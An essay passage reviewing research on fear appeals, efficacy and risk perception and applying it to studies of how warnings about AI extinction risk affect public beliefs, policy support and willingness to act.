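Witte therefore predicts that people who perceive a high threat and low efficacy will reject the advice *because* they are afraid. They may look like people who never took the threat seriously, but the two groups need opposite treatment. A stronger threat might get an unconcerned person's attention, but it would give someone already controlling their fear more to avoid.

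### The dispute as a formula

Researchers can write the disagreement about fear and efficacy as one equation:

response = a + b(threat) + c(efficacy) + d(threat × efficacy)

Researchers estimate a, b, c and d from data. The response is a when threat and efficacy are both zero. One extra point of threat changes the response by b for someone with no efficacy, and one extra point of efficacy changes it by c for someone who perceives no threat. Each point of efficacy changes the effect of threat by d, so one extra point of threat changes the response by b + d(efficacy).

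In the additive version, d is zero, so fear adds the same amount whether or not people think they can do anything. This is close to the psychologist Stephen Sutton's theory, in which people choose whatever course seems to have the best expected result. In the interactive version, which Rogers and Witte both favoured, d is positive, so fear works better on people with a stronger sense of efficacy. For people with no sense of efficacy, fear still works, though less well, if b is positive, has no effect if b is zero, and backfires if b is negative.

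The two versions can imply different advice for a campaigner who has drafted a warning about AI. The draft asks readers to write to their legislators and has room for one more paragraph. On scales from 0 to 10, it leaves readers with a perceived threat of 4 and an efficacy of 2. A frightening paragraph would raise threat to 7, while a paragraph about earlier letters that changed a law would raise efficacy to 5. The response is readers' willingness to write, from 0 to 100.

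Suppose that in the additive version a = 10, b = 3, c = 2 and d = 0, and in the interactive version a = 30, b = −2, c = 0 and d = 0.5. These numbers are invented for the example.

| Warning | Threat | Efficacy | Additive score | Interactive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 4 | 2 | 26 | 26 |
| Draft plus frightening paragraph | 7 | 2 | 35 | 23 |
| Draft plus evidence that letters work | 4 | 5 | 32 | 32 |
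| Draft plus both paragraphs | 7 | 5 | 41 | 33.5 |

With the frightening paragraph, the additive score is 10 + (3 × 7) + (2 × 2) = 35, and the interactive score is 30 − (2 × 7) + (0.5 × 7 × 2) = 23. If the additive version is right, the campaigner should add the frightening paragraph. If the interactive version is right, that paragraph makes readers less willing to write than the draft did, and the campaigner should add the evidence about letters instead. In the interactive version of this example, more fear makes readers less willing to write only while efficacy, their belief that letters work, is below 4, the point at which −2 + (0.5 × efficacy) reaches zero. Above 4, more fear makes them slightly more willing.

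The two versions give the same score for each of two warnings, the draft and the draft with evidence about letters, so a researcher who tested only those two couldn't tell which version was right. The best test needs all four combinations of high or low threat with high or low efficacy, and few researchers have run it.

### What the meta-analyses found

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, combined the results of more than a hundred articles to estimate average effects. Stronger fear appeals went with more favourable attitudes to the advice (r = 0.14), stronger intentions to follow it (r = 0.11) and more of the recommended behaviour (r = 0.15). These correlations (r), which can range from −1 to 1, are small. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the differences in behaviour between people.

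Stronger fear appeals also produced more defensive responses, such as denial and avoidance (0.20). People who responded defensively were less likely to accept the advice (−0.18). Messages that conveyed a weaker sense of efficacy produced more defensiveness (−0.11). These results fit Witte's model.

Allen and Witte found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy. When efficacy was low, high-threat messages persuaded people more than low-threat messages did, which Witte had not expected. Few studies entered this part of the analysis, so it could have missed a real interaction, and the data were compatible with both the additive and the interactive versions. Allen and Witte still advise health campaigners that strong fear appeals work only with equally strong efficacy messages, which goes further than their result supports.

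Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, blamed the confusion on poor study designs. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, in all four combinations, and measured what people did. Six studies qualified. They reported effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. (This d is unrelated to the one in the formula.) By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

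Threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat, d = 0.71 for efficacy). When efficacy was low, the estimated effect of threat was negative but not quite statistically significant. This fits the interactive version, with b at zero or below.

The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 separate samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in total. It averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one outcome and found an overall effect of d = 0.29. At that size, a random person who saw the stronger fear appeal would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

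Fear appeals that contained an efficacy statement had an effect of 0.43, and those without one had an effect of 0.21. The researchers accepted the hypothesis that fear appeals work less well without an efficacy statement, but rejected the stronger hypothesis that they backfire without one. They also found no other circumstance in which fear appeals backfired on average.

### Why the two results differ

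Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained a statement about efficacy, but people who receive a message without one may already be confident. In one experiment in their data, a fear appeal about exercise with no efficacy statement had a very large effect on women's intentions (d = 1.42). The same appeal with statements about both kinds of efficacy had a smaller effect (d = 1.22). Most of the women probably already knew that they could exercise and that it was good for them. With only 40 women in each comparison, chance could also have produced much of the difference.

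The six experiments that Peters and colleagues used came closer to the condition in Witte's model, because the experimenters had tried to raise or lower efficacy. In the formula, b is the effect of threat on someone with no efficacy. The 0.21 is an average over people with whatever efficacy they happened to have, so it can be positive even if b is negative.

The analyses also measured different outcomes. One covered only behaviour, while the other combined it with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. The effect on behaviour is more useful to know, but that analysis included only six studies, so one or two unusual results could have shifted the averages. In the larger analysis, studies with efficacy statements may have differed in other ways from studies without them, so the statements may not have caused the gap between 0.43 and 0.21.

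Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, wrote that fear appeals work only in rare circumstances and that people with low efficacy react defensively. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that laboratory experiments do show effects on behaviour. Both sides eventually accepted that fear has at best a small effect on people with low efficacy unless the message also raises their efficacy, but they still disagreed about whether fear appeals backfire.

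Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, came closer to a direct test by separating messages that omitted efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it. Their 158 comparisons covered 19,736 people and measured intentions or behaviour. In 17 comparisons, the fear appeal included a statement that the recommended action might not work, for example that a person could catch HIV even while using a condom. These appeals still had a small positive effect (0.23). For messages that described the action as difficult, the effect was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither result supports the claim that fear usually backfires, but both come from few studies, and a message that raises doubt for a few minutes is a poor test of how people respond when they firmly believe that nothing works.

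They also found that fear appeals were significantly stronger when they said the recommended action would work (response efficacy), with an effect of 0.35 compared with 0.18 for messages without such a statement. Information about self-efficacy made no detectable difference. This contradicts Rogers and Witte, who thought people needed both. But the comparison is weak, because only one of the 84 papers had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy and measured intentions or behaviour. The analysis is also not independent of the one by Tannenbaum and colleagues. Dolores Albarracín worked on both, and all but 15 of the 158 comparisons appear to come from the earlier collection.

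All these researchers have found it easier to measure intentions than actions. The systematic review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covered 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw a flipchart without one.

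The evidence that a sense of efficacy helps is better than the evidence that fear backfires. A warning probably works better if it gives people good reason to think that an action will help. Fear without such a reason seems to have a small positive effect on most audiences, at least on what they say they will do. But it may drive away people who are already convinced that nothing can help, and researchers have hardly studied them.

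### Dread and unfamiliarity

Rogers and Witte both start from perceived threat, but neither explains why some dangers seem so much more threatening than others that kill more people. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied this from the 1970s by asking people to rate dozens of technologies and activities. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths fairly closely, unlike those of the other participants.

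Slovic found that two dimensions captured most of the differences between hazards. The first, "dread risk", is high for hazards that people feel are uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. The second, "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by scientists. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unknown risk had a weaker connection with perceived risk.

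Different kinds of AI fall at different points on the dimensions of dread and unfamiliarity. A superintelligence that escaped human control would score near the top of both, since it could kill everyone at once, nobody has ever seen one, and experts disagree about how it would behave. A chatbot that helps with homework scores low on dread, and its regular users are familiar with it. Slovic's classic surveys predate both, so these placements are inferences from his criteria. They suggest that getting used to chatbots may do little to reduce the fear of extinction, because using chatbots does not give anyone more control over later AI systems.

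Slovic also argued that an accident can alarm people out of proportion to the damage it does if they take it as a sign that nobody understands the technology well enough to control it. His example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which caused no immediate deaths but led to much stricter and costlier regulation. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 also did limited damage and may have had a similar effect.

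A warning that evokes dread may also weaken efficacy, because dread comes partly from a lack of control and efficacy is a sense of control. A writer who stresses that nobody can control AI may therefore raise perceived threat and lower efficacy at the same time. In the invented example, if the frightening paragraph raised threat to 7 but also cut efficacy from 2 to 1, the additive score would still rise from 26 to 33. The interactive score would drop to 19.5, the lowest of all.

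### Sharing and costly action

Health experiments usually ask people to protect themselves. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested messages about climate change, a danger that no one can avert alone. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or a control group. One intervention presented facts about the effects of climate change in the gloomy style of many news reports.

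The team measured four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a social media post about eating less meat and dairy, and effort on a tree-planting task. In that task, people could do the tedious work of checking rows of numbers, and the more pages they completed, the more real trees the researchers paid to have planted.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But none of the 11 interventions, including this one, increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Other interventions had the largest effects on belief and policy support, but those effects were only between 2% and 3%.

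Sharing a post takes seconds and may make people feel they have done something, whereas the tree task took effort. A gloomy message may therefore be good at getting people to share information but poor at getting them to do anything that takes effort or sacrifice. If AI warnings work the same way, the enormous reach of Jacob Coxon's thread is weak evidence of how many readers did anything beyond sharing it.

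The experiment didn't test Witte's model, because the researchers didn't combine the gloomy message with high and low levels of efficacy. People who had just worked through an intervention may also have had less patience for a boring task than people in the control group. This could explain some of the drop in tree planting, but not why the gloomy message increased sharing.

### From quitting smoking to AI

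Most fear appeals concern something the listener can do alone. A smoker who quits reduces their own risk of cancer even if everyone else goes on smoking. Some AI risks, such as fraud using imitated voices, are similar, and the health research is a reasonable guide to those. Warnings about computer security also concern precautions people can take alone. *When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment with about 1,500 people in which a prominent, threatening warning produced more fear and stronger intentions to take precautions than a less noticeable, milder one, although both differences were small.

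Unlike with many health risks, one reader's action has almost no effect on the risk of extinction from AI. Bigsby and Albarracín classified 80% of the messages in their analysis as health messages. Fear appeals had an effect size of 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment, where a good result usually depends on many people acting together. The environmental figure comes from just 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitude, found an effect size of 0.24 for environmental and social issues. The environment is still probably a better guide than cancer to how people respond to warnings about AI.

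Fear appeals also had about twice the effect when they recommended something people had to do once, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), as when they recommended something people had to keep doing (0.21). So a frightening message would be less effective at getting people to campaign politically for years than at getting them to sign a petition.

The typical experiment also differs from how people hear about AI. Participants in the largest meta-analysis were 23 years old on average, and about four fifths of the samples were measured on the day they saw the message. Experimenters also made sure participants paid attention. Allen and Witte pointed out that researchers didn't know whether people at home would watch a frightening message or change the channel. The experiments may therefore underestimate avoidance, which Witte's model predicts when efficacy is low.

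Bigsby and Albarracín end with the advice to "Always include positive response efficacy information." A doctor recommending a tetanus vaccine can follow this advice honestly, because trials and long experience show that the vaccine works. Someone who warns about superintelligence can't offer the same assurance, since nobody has tested a treaty or a pause against it, and experts disagree about which measures would help. Researchers can at least test whether including a proposed remedy in a message about AI makes people more willing to act.

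Rogers and Witte both wrote about what a person can do and whether that person's action would work, but they left out collective efficacy. Their theories therefore don't clearly predict how a reader would respond if they thought that one letter to a legislator was useless but that a million would succeed.

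## What experiments with AI risk messages have found

Since 2023, at least ten research teams have shown people a message about AI risk and recorded their views afterwards. Messages about extinction usually make people think extinction is somewhat more likely. There is much less evidence that these messages lead people to act. All the fieldwork took place before the warnings of September 2026.

The most reliable of these studies are randomised experiments. Researchers assigned people by chance to different messages, or to no message, so any later difference between the groups should come from the messages. Other teams questioned the same people before and after a message. That is weaker evidence, because people may change an answer after thinking for longer or guessing what the researchers hope to hear.

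### Belief in the risk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, its co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned and challenged him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

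The poll asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares express as a rise from 50% to 70%. The shift in the median makes the overall change look bigger than it was, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

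Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the objections, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better. But chance is just as good an explanation, since only two experts changed their estimates.

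This audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though their question didn't ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Soares, who gave the talk, was a co-author of the study and the president of MIRI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The study also had no comparison group, since nobody heard a different talk.

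Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. Participants in three groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

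The extinction headlines probably made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. They raised ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about what would result if one reader in four moved up by a single point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

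Written arguments had even less effect in what Katja Grace and Nathan Young called a casual survey, run for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports that in the main round, 500 Americans estimated how likely advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or take away much of its power, read one short argument and answered again. Twenty per cent raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points.

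In an earlier round, however, Grace and Young had listed counterarguments under each argument, as they also did in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The Harvard audience also heard objections and still became more worried, but Soares was there to answer them. A warning printed alongside a rebuttal, as often happens in newspapers, may therefore have less effect than the same warning presented alone in an experiment.

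The largest reported increases come from the studies with the weakest designs. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis tested news articles and videos for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of threats to humanity. The organization's *Paper Summary* reports that the 500 American and Dutch participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos, including one of Elon Musk and one about Stephen Hawking, had more effect than articles. The study had no control group, and participants answered questions immediately before and after the article or video.

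In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Readers estimated their own change in concern, which is less reliable than comparing their answers before and after reading.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this argument. If it is right, people who read about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and job losses than people in the control group.

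They found no consistent sign of this. The closest result was in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how significant the impact of present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the first, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale.

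People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely within ten years. They rated the impact of both as about equally significant, which is odd because the catastrophe would end humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale was too narrow to show the difference, or people gave a high number to anything that sounded bad.

The experiments are good evidence against one version of the critics' argument, that fear of extinction makes readers worry less about other problems. But the critics are also concerned about which stories editors publish and which bills legislators find time for, and experiments that show people headlines can't detect changes in either. For example, a newspaper might replace an article about biased hiring software with one about superintelligence, even if its readers care about biased hiring software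 as much as before.

### Which messages people say would move them

Campaigners usually have to choose between messages, so some have asked people to rank them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

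Their method, maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, works as follows:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. They pick the most and the least compelling of the four.
3. They do this 15 times with different sets, so they see each message about three times on average.
4. The researchers turn the choices of all respondents into a score for each message. In the simplest version, a message gains a point whenever someone picks it as best and loses one whenever someone picks it as worst.

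This avoids a common problem with rating scales, where some people rate everything highly, and it produces a clear ranking. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about inequality and mental health.

Existential risk ranked last or second to last among the six themes for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this by describing it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". A single badly worded message can also pull down the average of a theme that has only three. The mental health average would have been about zero without one such message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real.

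The scores are purely relative. Suppose one respondent would have a 60% chance of signing a petition after reading about jobs and a 50% chance after reading about extinction, while another's chances would be 3% and 1%. MaxDiff records the same preference for the jobs message from both, even though the second respondent would almost certainly not sign after reading either. Under the simple scoring rule, every question adds one point and takes one away, so the 18 scores must add up to zero. Some messages must therefore score above zero and others below, whether all 18 would move people to act or none would.

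A message may also score low even though it frightens people. Someone might pick the extinction message as the least compelling because it bores them, because they don't believe it, or because it frightens them so much that they would rather not think about it. Trippenbach and colleagues favour the last two explanations. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience that they could connect to an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

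Grace and Young's survey also suggests that people may find a text compelling without changing their minds. They presented a dummy argument as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, although it was also the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger.

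Trippenbach and colleagues do not think the risk of extinction is small. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand rules that would prevent a catastrophe. They plan to campaign on jobs and children first, hoping that the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety tests and independent audits, would also guard against extreme risks. They admit that such a campaign might instead lead to narrow rules, like age limits on chatbots.

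### Real incidents, experts and victims

In July and August 2026, Engagious, an American research firm, looked for a message in favour of AI safety rules that would appeal to both conservatives and liberals. It used dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions from moment to moment. The firm ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

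In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, in August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks had sounded like guesswork in July, but now they seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

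Engagious attributes the change to the incident, and it may well be right, but it had also altered other parts of the script. In the second round it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The firm did not randomly assign participants to the scripts, and its summary omits the number of participants and their dial scores. A proper experiment would change only the passage about the attack.

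Musk, Altman and Amodei run companies that sell AI, so a listener could easily suspect them of advertising. The test did not include a warning from a scientist with no stake in the industry or from an employee who had resigned, so it does not show that people ignore experts.

Grace and Young tested an argument from expert opinion, and it raised estimates of the danger less than any of their other arguments. This may be because the wording gave a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe, while half of all participants gave answers of 11% or more. One reader of the results suggested that people had adjusted their answers towards the experts' lower number, which would mean that participants did listen to the experts.

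A real event may persuade people partly because they can picture it. Tabi Ward, an honours student, tested this with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises her results. Each participant read one story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Every story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the size of the problem.

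People were more concerned after reading any of the stories, and slightly more so if the story had an individual victim. According to the summary's text, this difference was due to vividness, since readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. But the last line of a figure caption describes those stories as *less* vivid.

The caption line is almost certainly a slip, because the coefficients support the text. The analysis coded a story about an individual as 1 and a statistical story as 2, so a negative number means that the statistical version produced less concern. The total effect was −0.06, of which −0.04 came through vividness. If the statistical stories had been more vivid, the −0.04 would mean that vividness made people less concerned, which contradicts the summary's argument.

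Ward's result is hard to apply to extinction, which has no victims yet. But the most compelling story in her study, about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that did not come from a news report. A writer can apparently make an imagined future vivid too, though vividness is not evidence of how likely the event is.

### Support for policies and willingness to act

The largest experiment in this field was about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They are economists and political scientists and declare no competing interests. They randomly assigned people to read either nothing or a fictitious politician's speech about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic speech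 predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. It did not detectably change how many people were willing to sign a Change.org petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points, respectively. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore fits those two statements better than the pessimistic one.

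Battiston and colleagues also invited people to sign a real petition. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign one, but only around 3% did. The polling company would not allow a link until the end of the survey, and some people may have lost interest by then. Even so, the gap suggests researchers should heavily discount what people say they will do about AI. The team could not trace signatures to the statements people had read, so we don't know whether the warning led more people to sign.

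About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and the groups no longer differed in their demand for government action. The American election and the collapse of the German government had happened between the surveys, and either could have outweighed the effect of a short text about AI. With roughly 750 people in each group, the second survey would probably have detected the warning's original effect if it had fully lasted, but could easily have missed an effect half that size.

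This experiment gives some reason to doubt the advice to campaign on jobs. In the MaxDiff test, Americans said that messages about jobs would be most likely to make them act, yet here a warning about jobs had no measurable effect on willingness to act. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups may explain why. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. One more text may also have had little to add because 45% of the control group was already willing to sign a petition.

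Only one of the randomised experiments focused on how an extinction warning affects support for particular policies. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger divided 1,200 Americans at random into four groups. Three groups read versions of an article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing.

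The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. So were people who thought regulation would work, and the hopeful article strengthened that belief, which is called response efficacy. Roniger's result fits the finding from health research that fear appeals work better when they encourage this belief. But she assigned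 people only to articles, so her result doesn't prove that believing regulation works makes people support it. Someone who already liked the idea of regulation would probably also say that it works.

Both the frightening and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intentions to read more about AI risks and to talk about them. Roniger warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have affected the results.

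### Why extinction messages can persuade and still rank last

The table lists the main studies, roughly from newest to oldest.

| Study | Participants | Method | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | Dial tests of two scripts | A real incident persuaded conservatives; executives' warnings did not | Several changes to the script; not randomised |
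| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Before and after | Mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | Self-selected audience; speaker co-wrote the study |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Ranking of 18 messages | Jobs first, existential risk last | Relative preference only |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in three countries | Randomised | Job warning raised demand for policy but not willingness to sign | Not about extinction; signatures not traceable to a message |
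| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Randomised | Extinction headlines slightly raised belief in the risk, with no consistent distraction | Immediate opinions only |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | Before and after | Average rise of 1.3 points in the main round | Informal; answers often hard to interpret |
| Roniger | 1,200 Americans | Randomised | Fear raised perceived risk most | One article for each tone |
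| Ward | 1,794 people in three countries | Two versions of each story, before and after | Individual victims raised concern slightly more than statistics | Mostly present harms |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch | Before and after | Estimate of extinction risk rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | No control group |

Hoes and Gilardi found that people became more convinced of the danger after reading an extinction message, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans ranked extinction below other messages. Both results can be right, because the first study compared an extinction message with no message and the second compared it with other messages. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 people in 100 would write to a legislator without any prompting, 24 after reading about extinction and 30 after reading about jobs. Researchers using a control group would find that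 the extinction message works, and researchers who asked people to rank the two messages would find that it comes below the jobs message.

Another difference is that most of the studies in which extinction messages succeeded measured belief, while the ranking exercise was about action. People who believe AI is dangerous often don't make it a political priority, as The Argument's poll of American voters showed. A message could therefore convince many more people of the danger without leading any of them to write a letter.

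Roniger's readers became more willing to support both regulation and a pause after reading about catastrophe, so Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public is too strong. But nobody has shown that an extinction message is the best way to win that support. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to a message about extinction, a message about jobs or no message, and then offer all of them the same real opportunity to act.

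Soares and the Existential Risk Observatory found that extinction messages work, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that they don't, but all of them want governments to do more about catastrophic risk, so their interests can't explain the disagreement. Those interests may still have influenced what they measured. An organisation that exists to raise awareness will count a higher estimate of extinction risk as a success, and one that plans to campaign on everyday harms has reason to ask which theme people prefer. The two university-led teams that each studied more than 10,000 people had no campaign to promote, and they found small or mixed effects.

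### Distress, action and duration

None of these studies measured whether a warning harms people. Roniger asked readers which emotions they had felt during the article, mainly to check that the version meant to frighten them did so. No team went back days later to ask about sleep, concentration or persistent worry. When the Existential Risk Observatory published its results, one reader objected to counting more terrified people as a success. A member of the organisation replied that he hadn't heard of anyone suffering much stress from its information. He said that learning about the risk had caused him stress at times, but that he never regretted knowing and that people have a right to be told. His argument about rights may be a good one, but his impression of how people cope is weaker evidence than answers from the 500 participants would have been.

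Evidence on behaviour is almost as scarce. Hoes and Gilardi measured petition signing as one of 19 outcomes, but their article concentrates on beliefs about risk and does not report the petition result. Battiston and colleagues counted real signatures but could not tell which signers had read the warning. None of the studies recorded whether people later joined a campaign, stored food, changed their savings or stopped reading about AI.

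How long the effects of extinction messages last is also unknown, since the only follow-up survey was about automation and jobs. As in the health research, participants could not always look away, since Battiston and colleagues made them answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. The experiments also tested a single exposure. One reading of five headlines can't show how people respond when they see the same warning on their phones dozens of times in a week, from friends as well as strangers, as some might.

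## Perceived lack of control, fatalism and the choice between giving up and acting

Two AI researchers have argued that predictions of doom make people miserable and passive. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". François Chollet, then at Google, said he sometimes heard from people so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped all long-term planning. According to The Decoder, they were reacting to distressed messages copied from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. One member wrote of "months of grief", and another of trouble sleeping, eating and focusing.

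These messages show that some people suffer, but they are poor evidence that such people give up, because the writers had joined a campaigning group's chat. LeCun also complained that a small, well-funded minority of frightened people had great influence over regulators, so even by his account fear leads some people to act. Neither he nor Chollet said how many people respond in each way.

A content writer who posted on an internet forum in 2023 fits their claim better. She first worried that ChatGPT would take her job. Then she came across an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and was soon spending every free moment looking up experts' estimates of the danger. She felt paralysed by the thought that she could do nothing about it, and struggled to motivate herself to save money or look for a job she liked. But she described herself as prone to existential anxiety, so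 the predictions may have made an existing tendency worse. She also hadn't entirely given up, since she was asking strangers for advice.

### Learned helplessness

The best-known explanation of passivity comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. Psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that dogs that had received 64 inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks in a different box, although they only had to jump over a low barrier. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, then graduate students, set out to discover why. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe their 1967 experiment:

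1. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel.
2. Each dog in a second group had a partner in the first. Its shocks started and stopped at the same moments as its partner's, but nothing it did made any difference.
3. A third group received no shocks.
4. The experimenters then put all the dogs in the box with the barrier.

The dogs that had been able to stop the shocks learned to jump, as did the dogs that had received none, but the dogs without control did not. They had received the same shocks as their partners, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference. In another experiment, dogs that first learned to stop shocks did not become passive after later receiving inescapable ones. Seligman and Maier called this protection immunisation.

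They defined control as a difference between two probabilities:

control = P(outcome if the animal acts) − P(outcome if it does not)

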